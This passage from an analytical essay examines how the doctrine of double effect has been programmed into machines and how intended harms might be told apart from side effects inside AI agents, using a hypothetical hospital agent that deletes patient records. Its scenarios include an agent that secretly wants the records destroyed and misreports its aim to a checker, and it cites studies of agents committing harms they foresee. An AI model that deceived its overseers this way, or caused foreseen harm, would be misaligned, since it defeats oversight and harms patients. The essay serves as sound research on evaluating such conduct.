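
Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, look for statistical traces of intention in an agent's behavior, without referring to its beliefs or goals. They take five such traces from neuroscience: an intentional action competes with real alternatives, persists despite distractions, draws on the agent's own past actions, does not follow automatically from any one event, and responds to complex patterns in the agent's surroundings.

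Each criterion is measured as a quantity of information. For persistence, suppose an agent deletes volumes in 40 per cent of all runs but in only 10 per cent of runs with a warning. If it deletes them despite a warning, that run adds log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits to its score for resisting distraction.

This could help to separate deliberate actions from reflexes, which is Pandžić and colleagues' aim. They say that their definitions largely do not depend on the content of goals, but that content is what distinguishes a side effect from a means. An agent that overrode the warning in order to cut the bill would score the same 2 bits as one that wanted the records gone. Their measure of competition also gives an odd result for single-minded agents. It is the uncertainty that remains about an action once the circumstances are known, so an agent that always deletes in a given situation scores zero, however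 determined it is. Pandžić and colleagues do say that no single measure is enough.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, come closer to supplying the missing utilities. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, which goal in a pair would be worse to lose and which harm in a pair would be more severe to commit. They used the probabilities of its answers to fit a score to each goal and each harm. When one goal scores 2 points above another, the model judges the higher-scoring goal worse to lose about 88 per cent of the time. A single scale was enough for goals, and another for harms, because the order of the scores matched the model's preference in 99 per cent of the pairs of goals and 98 per cent of the pairs of harms.

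Jaipersaud and Creager then presented conflicts in which the model could keep a goal only by committing a harm. A simple formula that added the two scores explained more than half of the variation in the model's choices, including for combinations of goal and harm that they had not used to fit the formula. This gives some support to treating the model as if it weighed a goal against a harm, as the hospital's agents weigh 10 against 2. But the formula leaves the rest of the variation unexplained, so the sums are only a rough guide to what the model will choose.

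They also split the rate of harmful actions into how often the agent reaches the choice and how often it then chooses harm, which would be useful in any test of this kind. Suppose that an agent commits the harm in 10 runs out of 100, refuses in 10, and in the other 80 gets sidetracked or never discovers the conflict. Its rate of harm is only 10 per cent, but it chose harm in half of the runs where it made a choice. In their simulated office tasks, low rates of harm came mostly from runs in which the agent never reached a decision, not from refusals.

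The harm in these conflicts is always the only way to keep the goal, so they all have the structure of version B. The scores measure how much harm the model will accept as a means, but not whether it would accept more as a side effect. Testing that would require matched conflicts in which keeping the same goal causes the same harm but does not depend on it.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' definition to separate deception from accidentally misleading someone, but it assesses intent at the level of design instead of testing individual agents. It counts an outcome as intentional if causing that outcome is the reason the algorithm has the structure it has. This may be a fair test of a developer who builds a system to deceive, but it would fail to detect intent in the version C agent, because nobody designed that agent to have the goal of getting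 rid of the records.

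## How has double effect been programmed into machines?

To write a program that follows the doctrine, a programmer has to turn each condition into something a computer can check. Two are fairly easy. The programmer can label certain actions as forbidden, and can give every effect a number so that the computer can weigh the good against the harm. It is much harder to make the computer work out, from a description of the situation, whether a harm is a means to the good effect.

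Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya's 2007 trolley program was a logic program, a list of if-then rules from which a computer draws conclusions. One rule labelled the death of the man on the footbridge an intentional killing, another labelled the death on the side track unintentional, and a third ruled out intentional killings. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, objected that this amounts to telling the program the answer. The facts listed in the program didn't determine which label a death should get, so every new case needed a new program.

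### Tracing causes

Berreby and colleagues put the moral rules in a separate layer from their description of the trolley case. The description uses the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about how events change the world over time. Each event has preconditions and effects, which the program uses to link events into chains.

In their footbridge case, five workmen are on section 4 of the main track, and the agent can push an onlooker onto section 2. The program infers that the train will hit the onlooker and that the crash will stop it before it reaches the five. It forbids the push because one of its moral rules prohibits any action that leads to an undesirable event which in turn prevents another undesirable event. Three similar rules deal with the other combinations of causing and preventing good and bad events. The program permits throwing the switch, which also leads to a death, because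 that death prevents nothing: the train has already left the main track.

The program by Berreby and colleagues would forbid version B of the hospital case, where the loss of the records leads to the lower bill. In version A, it would detect no causal path from the loss to the bill. But because Berreby and colleagues treat using a harm as equivalent to intending it, their program doesn't record what the agent wants and so can't detect version C. If the provider charges for the disk, an agent that wants the records gone sets off the same events as the version A agent and gets the same verdict.

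Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* replaces their old labels with a counterfactual test. A harm is a means if the goal would not have come about without it. The program finds the action that explains what happened, sets the harm to false regardless of its causes, and checks whether the goal still follows. In the terror-bombing case, the war does not end when the civilians' deaths are set to false, so the program counts the deaths as a means. In the tactical-bombing case, the war still ends, so the program counts them as a side effect.

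This test puts Bennett's question about the two bombers in a form that a computer can answer, and it distinguishes version A from version B. It fails when the agent has a fallback. Suppose the version B agent would have closed the archive through a slow form if it had failed to destroy the records. The bill would then have fallen even if the records had survived, so the test wrongly classifies their loss as a side effect. Berreby and colleagues avoided counterfactuals because of cases like this, including the one about Suzy's and Billy's rocks. Their program would follow the path from the lost records to the lower bill and ignore the unused form. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia later added counterfactuals to their approach in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018).

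Pereira and Saptawijaya also tried to program Kamm's doctrine of triple effect. In the loop case, the trolley has to hit the man for the five to survive, so their double-effect test forbids turning it. For triple effect, they add a check on whether anyone had to put the man on the track. He is already there, so the program permits turning the trolley. When the agent must also push him onto the loop, both doctrines forbid it. These verdicts match Kamm's, but hers depend on what the agent acts in order to bring about, which the program does not represent. The extra check would also seem to permit terror bombing, since nobody had to move the civilians into the city.

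### The robot that may not lie and the house that would not evacuate

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents a software library that evaluates a robot's options against several moral principles, including double effect. The library builds on a formal version of the doctrine that Martin Mose Bentzen developed in 2016. Users have to specify the available actions, their consequences, the equations that connect them, a utility for each, and the consequences the agent intends.

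HERA then permits an action under double effect if it passes five checks:

1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one, meaning that the good one would not have happened without it.
5. The utilities of the action's consequences add up to more than zero.

In one example, a care robot gets the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. His false belief has a utility of −1 and his better health has a utility of 5, so the total is positive. HERA still forbids the lie, because he would not have exercised without the false belief.

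In another example, an overloaded boat is sinking, and the crew can save three people by throwing the biggest man into the sea. Surprisingly, HERA permits this. Lindner and colleagues explain that throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, since he would have drowned anyway when the boat sank. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) acknowledge that the but-for test gives the wrong result in this kind of case. Under that test, a bullet that kills a man already dying of poison does not count as a cause of his death.

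But the boat example has another problem, which a better definition of causation would not fix. Suppose a helicopter had been about to rescue the big man and nobody else, so that throwing him overboard really does cause his death. HERA's checks would still permit the act. In the equations, the other three survive because he leaves the boat, not because he dies, so his death isn't a means to anything. The total is also still positive (3 − 1 = 2). This is the closeness problem, and the software's answer to it depends on how the modeller set up the variables.

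HERA's verdict depends on whose values set the utilities. With the version A agent's own values, deleting the records still totals 7, and HERA would allow it. With the version C agent's values, the loss of the records would even count as a good consequence. The utilities need to reflect the hospital's values instead, and if the hospital rates the loss at −1,000, both agents fail the test.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe how a reasonable-looking set of utilities went wrong in Juno, a reimplementation of HERA. They modelled a fire in a smart home after dark. The house could turn on the lights and try to evacuate people, who could leave only if they could see. Safety had a utility of 10, and having the lights on had a utility of −1 because it uses electricity. The designers expected the house to turn on the lights and get everyone out, but it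 would not evacuate anyone.

The condition responsible was the fourth, against using a bad consequence as a means. The lights were a but-for cause of people escaping, and they had a negative utility, so the total of 9 in favour of evacuation made no difference. (In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print, turning on the lights breaks the second condition too, because the model lists the lights being on as an intended consequence.)

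Philosophers who limit the doctrine to grave harms would avoid this problem, since a lit bulb is not a grave harm. HERA's fourth condition applies to anything with a negative number, however small. The designers of Juno could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights themselves would then be neutral, and using electricity doesn't help anyone escape.

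That would get people out of the house, but the same move would excuse version B. A modeller could classify "the archive finds no copy" as neutral and treat "the patients lose their records" as a further consequence. Setting a minimum size for the harms that the fourth condition covers would be safer, because it would permit the lights without excusing the agent in version B. Dennis and Fisher add that engineers should also verify particular verdicts, such as that the house always evacuates when there is a fire, because the people affected could have read the smart-home model and approved it without noticing the problem.

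Agents usually carry out a series of steps, so a check on single actions may miss how one step relies on the harm done by another. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) applies HERA-style checks to whole plans. A person can suggest a change, such as having a care robot beg its owner to exercise instead of lying to him. The planner makes a new plan with that change, and the software explains how the two plans differ morally. The hospital could use such a tool to ask for a plan that copies the records before deleting the volume.

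### Deleting the victim from the description

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) is the most detailed attempt. It criticises the earlier logic programs for lacking a proper way to represent states of mind. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but doesn't know that Moe owns the knife. A program that treats knowledge like any other relation can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and wrongly conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer.

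In the hospital case, the same mistake would be to conclude that the version A agent intends to delete the only copy of the records because it intends to delete a volume. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord prevent this with special operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do.

In their formalization, an action complies with double effect if it satisfies these clauses:

- **F1.** The action is not forbidden.
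- **F2.** Its net utility is above a chosen threshold γ. The program takes the value of the states that the action starts, subtracts the value of the states that it ends, and adds up the results for every moment up to some time limit.
- **F3.** The agent intends at least one good effect (F3a) and no bad effect (F3b).
- **F4.** No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

A fifth clause, F5, would require the agent to wish that it did not have to act. It would exclude an agent that deletes one ward's records to save the rest but is glad of the excuse to delete them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think the clause captures part of what the doctrine is for, but they leave it out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if the situation were different.

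F4 depends on what they call the means operator. To check whether a harm is a means to some good, the program lists the objects that the harm mentions. It then deletes every formula that mentions any of them from its description of the situation. If what remains implies that the good does not happen, the harm was a means. (The printed formula keeps the wrong half of the description, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

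They tested this on two trolley cases, each with two people on the main track. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley. Each death has a utility of −1, and the threshold is 0.5, so saving two people is enough even though one dies. Deleting every formula about the third person makes no difference to the switch case, because the trolley still leaves the main track. In the push case, the deletion leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so it kills the other two. The third person's death is therefore a means, and the push fails F4.

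| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the description | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result of F4 | passes | fails |

Checking F1 and F3 for both cases took another 0.57 seconds in total. These times are short, but the descriptions are tiny. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that no procedure can settle every question in a logic this expressive, so the program might run indefinitely on a larger description. Their version also cannot handle uncertainty.

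The means operator can go wrong even in a very small case. Suppose a description of version A contains four statements:

1. The provider charges for the volume as long as it exists.
2. Deleting the volume ends its existence.
3. The records exist only on the volume, so deleting it loses them.
4. The agent deletes the volume.

Version A can pass or fail depending on how the programmer writes the harm, even though the agent, its plan and the billing stay the same. If the harm is written as lost(records), the operator removes only statement 3. The other statements still imply that the charge ends, so the loss is a side effect and version A passes F4. If the harm is written as destroyed(volume, records), it also mentions the volume, so the operator removes all four statements. Nothing is then left to end the charge, and the program treats the bill as unchanged. It therefore classifies destroying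 the records as a means of lowering the bill, and version A fails.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition becomes less intuitive when the two events share an object. Their example is breaking a window with a bat. Removing both the bat and the window would prevent the breakage, but so would removing the window alone. The operator happens to give the right answer about the window, but it gives the wrong one in version A, where the harm and the saving share the volume.

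Version B can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the description has a general rule that the archive charges as long as it holds a copy of anything. The rule doesn't mention these records, so it remains when the operator removes everything about them. The archive is now empty and costs nothing, so the program calculates that the bill would have been lower without the records. It classifies their loss as a side effect, although losing them was the agent's means of saving money. Thomson's check of imagining that the victim vanishes failed in version B for the same reason. Setting the loss to false, as Pereira and Saptawijaya do, avoids both mistakes if the loss has its own variable.

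### What the checker has to be told

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hope that engineers could add their check to any AI system, including a neural network, much as they already run software that verifies other software. They recognise that the check requires information about the system's intentions. They imagine two self-driving cars in the same situation, with the same utilities and the same available actions. Each must hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can, so only the other car complies with double effect.

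They therefore set out a "gray box requirement", under which a checker must be able to establish at any moment what the system intends, what it does not intend, and what it is forbidden to do. People can supply the prohibitions. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), which reuses the double-effect conditions in new simulations, bases one prohibition on the idea that killing is wrong because it cuts a person off from every goal they might have reached. The intentions have to come from the system itself, but the programs described so far either rely on a human to supply them or do without them.

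| | Source of the agent's aims | How much good is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira and Saptawijaya | The programmer names the goal | No weighing |
| Berreby and colleagues | None: using a harm counts as intending it | The harm may not affect more people than the good does |
| Lindner and colleagues | The modeller lists them for each action | The utilities add up to more than zero |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Formulas about what the agent intends | Net utility above a chosen threshold |

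*Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey of ethical principles for AI, describes the doctrine as requiring the good to outweigh the harm "sufficiently". Of the entries in the last column, only the chosen threshold can set how much is sufficient.

Even in the trolley simulations, the intention to save the two people came from the researchers. They specified that the agent ought to save them and that it believed it ought to, and the intention followed logically from those statements. This is reasonable for an old-fashioned planning program, which receives an explicit goal and searches for steps that lead to it. It is harder for a system trained to maximise a reward. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest giving such a system explicit goal states as well as a reward, but a hospital that rents a language model can't add them afterwards.

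The system's utilities would not be enough to show what it intends either. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they don't expect to succeed. A checker could ask the system what it intends, but would then have to trust the answer. The behavioural definition of intention that Ward and colleagues propose could in principle identify the system's intentions, but only after someone had run the right interventions on the system.

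This limits what a double-effect checker could do for the hospital. Suppose the provider charges for the disk, and a version C agent reports that it only wants to lower the bill. The agent's plan passes F3 because the reported aim is good, and it passes F4 because the loss does not cause the saving. The checker gives the same verdict as it would for a version A agent, because the two agents differ only in their aims, and the version C agent has misreported its own. The checker is more useful against version B, where it can find the problem in the billing rules without knowing the agent's motives, if someone has described those rules correctly.

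### Language models as judges of other people's harms

Language models can classify the harm in a story as permissible or impermissible without anyone writing out the causes and intentions in logic. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces the OffTheRails benchmark to test whether the models' verdicts depend on the difference between means and side effects.

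The researchers started with two causal diagrams, one in which an action causes a harm that leads to something good, and one in which the action causes the harm and the good separately. They also varied whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether the agent caused it or merely failed to prevent it, which makes eight versions of each story. GPT-4 filled in the details for 50 scenarios, giving 400 items. The researchers tested 80 of these, from 10 scenarios with mild harms and mild benefits, on 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

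People judged a harm less permissible and more intended when it was a means to an end. Both models showed the same pattern. The effects on people's ratings were small, an estimated 0.09 for permissibility and 0.19 for intention. Whether the harm was avoidable had a larger effect, 0.24 for permissibility and 0.33 for intention. The models' intention ratings were often neutral or the lowest possible, so they are weaker evidence than the models' permissibility ratings.

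Some of the items also have doubtful labels. In one, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of it. The benchmark classes this harm as a means, and the text includes the words "as a means to". But the renovation would have improved the park just as much if residents had somehow kept the use of it during the work, so by the counterfactual test their loss is a side effect. A model that rates this item as a means may be responding to the wording instead of working out the causes.

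GPT-4's difficulty in writing the items supports that suspicion. When Fränken and colleagues had it produce both causal structures together, it did not reliably tell them apart, so they had to generate each one separately and check the results. Those models are now old, and later ones may well do better, but the problem shows that a model can give the expected verdicts on means and side effects without being able to write cases that keep the two distinct.

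Newer studies mostly use the trolley cases. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) cites the contrast between the lever and the footbridge as its clearest evidence that models reproduce the structure of familiar human judgments, since a model that only counted lives would approve of both actions. Gemini, though, was willing to push. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models also disagreed about the footbridge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ruled out the push because it uses the stranger "as a mere means to an end", and contrasted pushing with redirecting an existing threat.

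That is a clear statement of the distinction, but many philosophy textbooks and web pages say the same about the footbridge, so a model could have learned the answer along with the example. Wording can also affect a model's answers. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tests for this by running each version of the trolley and footbridge questions 100 times, with changes such as reversing the order of the options. In one version, "yes" means leaving the lever alone, so a model that consistently chose to save the five would never answer yes. A test of whether a model understands double effect would need similar controls and, preferably, unfamiliar stories.

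### From verdicts to conduct

A model that draws the distinction perfectly when judging others might still fail to apply it when acting. The hospital agent's instructions don't describe the loss as a means or a side effect. The agent has to work that out from a billing page and a list of volumes, then use the answer when choosing which command to issue.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) directly measures the gap between a model's judgments and its actions. It asks a model what would be right in a situation described in the third person, then makes the model the agent in a matching situation and records what it does. The paper reports that a model can call an action wrong as an observer and then take it, and that post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, determines whether models act on their own judgments. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found a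 related weakness in repeated games where the moral choice conflicted with the agent's interests. Agents often failed to act on the moral context even when the researchers made it explicit, especially if they would lose something by doing so.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In that study, the models' choices matched their own verdicts about what was right rather than their predictions of what people would do. But those choices were answers to written dilemmas, so they are closer to verdicts than to the commands an agent issues while doing a task.

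*SEAM* (2026) is closer to the hospital case. It tests agents that operate a computer through its screens, on tasks where no single screen reveals the harm. In the hospital case, one page might show which volume holds the patient records, another might show that no other copy exists, and the agent's last click would delete the volume. In the control versions, the pages stay the same but someone states the harm in one sentence. Comparing results with and without that sentence helps to separate agents that never put the facts together from agents that go ahead regardless. *SEAM* concludes that computer-use agents know the harm and commit it anyway.

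A model could knowingly cause harm in any of the three versions of the hospital case, so testing for double effect requires a narrower comparison. In the ventilator emergency, a strict reading of the doctrine permits deleting the records to free up space but not to trigger a restart. Suppose a model gives those two verdicts when asked about another agent. Researchers could then have it act in a realistic version of each emergency, 100 times each. If it deleted the records in 40 runs of each, the distinction in its verdicts would have had no effect on its conduct.

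## How would a goal differ from a foreseen side effect inside a model?

Agents of versions A, B and C would all issue the same delete command, but they would plan around it differently. Michael Bratman explained this kind of difference in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, and Lagioia and Sartor applied his account of intention to machines. Bratman asked what intentions do for people who have little time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

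Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), uses his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening to illustrate what intentions do. It gives him a further problem to solve, how to get from the hotel to the airport. Intentions also rule out conflicting options, so he can't take the afternoon limousine because he already plans to meet a friend then. And when the time comes, an intention normally controls what he does. If he has planned to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will try to get one.

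*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the last role as tracking whether attempts succeed, and adds that agents can expect a side effect without intending it. A traveller who expects jet lag doesn't work out how to get it, turn down plans that would prevent it, or try again if it doesn't appear.

Each role gives a different reason to look, or not to look, for other copies of the hospital's patient records. Suppose somebody once copied the records to another storage account and forgot about it. The agents in versions B and C both have a reason to look for that copy, because it would keep the archive on the bill in version B and prevent the loss that the agent wants in version C. The version A agent doesn't share either reason, but it might still look if it gave the records some weight, because finding a copy would mean that deleting the volume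 did no harm. What an agent does after finding the copy is therefore better evidence than the search, because only the agents in versions B and C would delete it.

Suppose the hospital also asks the agent to put each patient's record on a website where the patient can read it. The version A agent can do this before it deletes the volume. The request conflicts with a plan the other two already have.

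Finally, suppose the provider recovers 300 records from the deleted volume. The version A agent is finished, because it has ended the charge, while the other two still have to delete those 300. The legal text *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* makes the same point about people, that an action has at least partly failed if an intended effect doesn't happen, but whether a side effect happens is irrelevant. "Irrelevant" is slightly too strong for a version A agent that would mildly prefer to keep the records, since it would count the recovery as a bonus.

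None of this separates B from C, because an agent can intend a means as firmly as an end. The two should behave differently only when losing the records stops saving money. Even then the difference may not show, because, as Bratman points out, intentions resist reconsideration. Someone who arrives at a theatre and finds the tickets more expensive than expected may reasonably go in anyway, even if they would have chosen a concert on reconsidering, because rethinking takes effort and upsets other plans. A version B agent might likewise decide to get rid of the records, read that the archive has become free, and carry on, which would make it look like version C. A tester should change the billing before the agent has made a plan, and compare those runs with others in which the change comes halfway through.

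*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd et al., 2026) turns Bratman's account into properties that researchers can look for inside a network. It defines a goal as a state that forms before the action begins, can lead to different steps in different surroundings, and lasts while the agent acts. In version B, then, a state that represents getting rid of the records should exist before the agent writes the first fragment of its command. If researchers copied that state into an agent at a hospital that keeps its records in a database and two spreadsheets, that agent should try to delete all three. The version A agent's state represents ending a charge, so if researchers copied that state instead, the hospital agent should delete whatever costs money and leave free copies alone.

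### Expecting a loss and aiming at it

All three agents expect the loss, so a probe that detects a representation of it shows at most that the agent foresaw it. Measuring how the agent values the loss would identify version C, but it would not separate A from B, because those two agents have the same values and neither has anything like malice. They differ in what they believe lowers the bill. The version B agent represents the saving as a result of the loss, while the version A agent represents it as a result of deleting the disk.

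Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* raises a related difficulty about the two bombers. If both believe that killing children and destroying munitions would each weaken the enemy, it is puzzling that the terror bomber aims at the children at all. The fact that he chose the worse of two effective plans may be enough to explain why he is wrong. If their beliefs differ, nothing in the story rules out that the strategic bomber would also have aimed at the children had she believed that killing them would work.

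Di Nucci is criticizing the doctrine of double effect, but the second possibility matters in practice for the hospital. A version A agent that learned about a compliance archive would immediately become a version B agent, with no change in its values. So finding that the loss was a side effect in one run is poor evidence that the agent would refuse to use such a loss as a means in another.

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the property of being about something, which even a map or a sentence can have. An agent's internal state can therefore be about patient records without the agent having any plans for them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod's argument that a language model's words are about things in the world because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and those things. The paper replies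 that even if this is right, it leaves open whether the model does any of this intentionally.

If the representation affects the agent's choice, researchers still need to know the direction of the effect, because an expected harm can change a decision by holding the agent back. In Bratman's version of the bombing case, which Di Nucci quotes, the strategic bomber knows there is a school beside the munitions plant and "has worried a lot about it" before deciding that the raid's benefits outweigh the harm. The children's deaths enter his deliberation as a reason against the raid, and he would decide sooner if he could forget about the school.

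Evidence that the loss was a goal would therefore have three parts. The representation of the loss has to be active before the agent chooses its command, since a representation that appears only afterwards may just reflect the agent reading the results. It has to influence which steps the agent takes, such as whether it searches for copies. And removing or reversing it has to change the plan in the way the hypothesis predicts.

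### Do capable agents have to model what they do?

If the agent had no model of the consequences of its actions, there would be nothing to remove or reverse. Two theorems suggest that sufficiently capable agents must have such a model, but the hospital case doesn't meet all the conditions of either theorem.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent keeps making nearly optimal decisions when its surroundings change in a wide variety of known ways, its decisions contain an approximate causal model of those surroundings. The approximation becomes exact as the decisions become optimal. In the proof, they recover the model by finding the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another.

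For example, suppose an agent can pay 3 for insurance that pays out 10 if a data centre floods. It should buy whenever the chance of a flood is above 0.3. A tester tells the agent that they will flood the building themselves with probability p. If the natural chance of a flood is q, the total chance is p + (1 − p)q. If an optimal agent starts to buy when p reaches 0.125, then 0.125 + 0.875q = 0.3, so the tester can infer from its purchases that q is 0.2. The proof applies many such changes to many variables to work out which variables cause which, including some that the agent never observes.

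The theorem covers only decisions that don't change the agent's surroundings, such as buying insurance, which doesn't affect whether the building floods. Deleting a volume does change them. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such decisions, but they don't prove it.

The theorem also covers only variables that influence something the agent values. It covers the loss in version B, because the loss lowers the bill, and in version A if the agent assigns negative value to the loss. An agent that values only a low bill, and is charged only for the disk, could perform perfectly without learning what happens to the records. Such an agent would be dangerous in a different way, because it would cause the loss by accident rather than as a foreseen side effect.

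Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow for actions that change the world. Their agent receives a goal, which may be a chain of up to n smaller goals, and its chance of success falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. They prove that anyone who can observe how it responds to different goals can work out the probability P that an action leads to a particular next state, with

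error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, either of which would count as success. The goal it starts to pursue must have the better chance of success, or nearly the better chance, so enough of these choices can be used to estimate the probabilities. When the true probability is 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle chains of 51 goals gives an error of at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. The method was also tested on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

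The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, the same perfect agent gives an error of up to about 0.02, which is compatible with a model in which the event never happens. An agent could be excellent at its job even if its model omits the fact that one command in a hundred corrupts a backup. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate results.

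The proof also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, that the rules of its world don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Destroying the only copy of some records violates the last assumption, because no sequence of actions will bring them back. The proof therefore doesn't cover the kind of harm that matters most to the hospital.

Another difficulty is that an investigator has to know either the agent's goal or its model of the world already to infer the other from its behaviour. The hospital knows neither its agent's goal nor what the agent believes about the bill. It could give the agent goals and observe its behaviour, but the method Richens and colleagues use to infer the model assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal it receives, and a version C agent has a goal of its own.

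The theorems still give reason to expect that a highly capable agent has learned a good deal about what its commands do. Richens and colleagues note that the theorems prove only that the agent has a world model, not that it uses that model to plan.

### Changing what the agent expects

Suppose researchers had found the pattern of activations that encodes an agent's expectation that the records will be lost, and could alter it without disturbing anything else. They could suppress the pattern, so the agent no longer expected the loss. They could reverse the value the agent places on the loss, from −2 to 2. Or they could disconnect the pattern from the expected benefit, so the agent still expected the loss but no longer believed it would lower the bill.

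The table shows what each agent should do, using the earlier values. In versions A and B, the saving is worth 10 and the loss is worth −2, while in version C the saving is worth nothing and the loss is worth 10. Deleting takes effort worth −1, and leaving the volume alone is worth 0. The number in brackets is what deleting is now worth to the agent.

| The expected loss | Version A | Version B | Version C |
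|---|---|---|---|
| Present before the command | yes | yes | yes |
| Suppressed | deletes (9) | stops (−1) | stops (−1) |
| Value reversed | deletes (11) | deletes (11) | stops (−11) |
| Cut off from the saving | deletes (7) | stops (−3) | deletes (9) |

The first row does not distinguish between the three versions. Suppressing the expected loss identifies version A, because only that agent expects to save money without the loss. Reversing the loss's value identifies version C, and cutting the link between the loss and the saving identifies version B. If the agent is one of these three versions, any two of these three interventions are enough to identify it.

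Using all three interventions can reveal an agent that fits none of the types in the table. For example, an agent might destroy the records to hide a billing fraud. Under the guarantees described earlier, researchers could not distinguish it from an agent that wants the loss for its own sake. If it values hiding the fraud at 10 and the loss itself at −2, and doesn't care about the bill, it should stop deleting the records when researchers suppress the expected loss but still delete them under the other two interventions. No column of the table has that pattern, so the researchers would know to look for another benefit.

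The size of a change matters as well as its direction. If researchers made the loss worth −20 to every agent, all three would stop, and the experiment would show only that they take the loss into account. Stopping can also mean that the intervention has damaged the network. Once the loss no longer helps it, a version B agent should look for another way to cut the bill, such as closing the archive through the slow form. If it produces gibberish instead, researchers can't infer anything about its aims from the result.

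In version A, suppressing the expected loss may change nothing, or it may remove a restraint. Suppose the effort of copying the records first is worth −1. Copying and then deleting is worth 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, more than the 7 from deleting straight away, so the agent makes the copy. If it stops expecting a loss, deleting straight away is worth 9, so it skips the copy. An agent that valued the loss at −20 and couldn't copy the records would have left the volume alone, and suppressing the expectation would cause the deletion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly assumes that people who regret causing a harm will tend to avoid it or keep it small. If suppressing the expected harm makes an agent more destructive, that is good evidence that the harm was not its goal. The risk of making the agent more destructive is also a reason to run such experiments only on a copy of the hospital's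 system.

The researchers would still be misled by an agent that deletes a volume only because the absence of another copy spares it a fee. This agent would stop if it no longer expected the records to be lost, since it would then expect to pay. It would therefore look like version B when researchers suppress the loss or cut it off from the saving. Bratman's first role distinguishes the two, because this agent would never go looking for a forgotten copy to delete.

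Suppressing the expected loss too late can produce the opposite error. A version B agent may work out that losing the records would lower the bill, write down "delete the volume to save money", and then follow its note. Suppressing the expected loss when it issues the command would then make no difference, and the agent would look like version A. The suppression has to start before the agent reads the billing page.

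### A goal that the model keeps rebuilding

All this assumes that there is a goal to find. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that there is no strong evidence that language models have the forms of agency people attribute to them. The hospital can leave that question open, because it only needs to know whether the deletion depended on the expected loss, and that could be true whether or not the system's agency is genuine. If the agent responded inconsistently across runs of the experiments, the right conclusion would be that it had no stable aim regarding the records.

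A more specific worry comes from the structure of language models, which have a fixed number of layers. Passing information from one fragment of text to a later one uses up a layer each time, so a state that forms in the upper layers can't travel far. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model derives its goal again from the instructions at each step, rather than carrying it forward, then compares it with the progress visible in the text so far and continues with what remains.

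If they are right, a goal suppressed at one step would return at the next, so researchers would have to suppress it at every step. In version C, the hospital's instructions mention only the bill, so the model could not get the goal of destroying records from them. Under their proposal, either the weights would have to supply that goal afresh at every step, or the model must have written it down earlier, where a monitor might see it.

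Besides keeping a goal active over time, persistence can also mean keeping to it when obstacles appear. The models in that study did not reliably do this over the short stretches of text examined. A model like that might form the aim of removing the records and then drop it when the first command failed.

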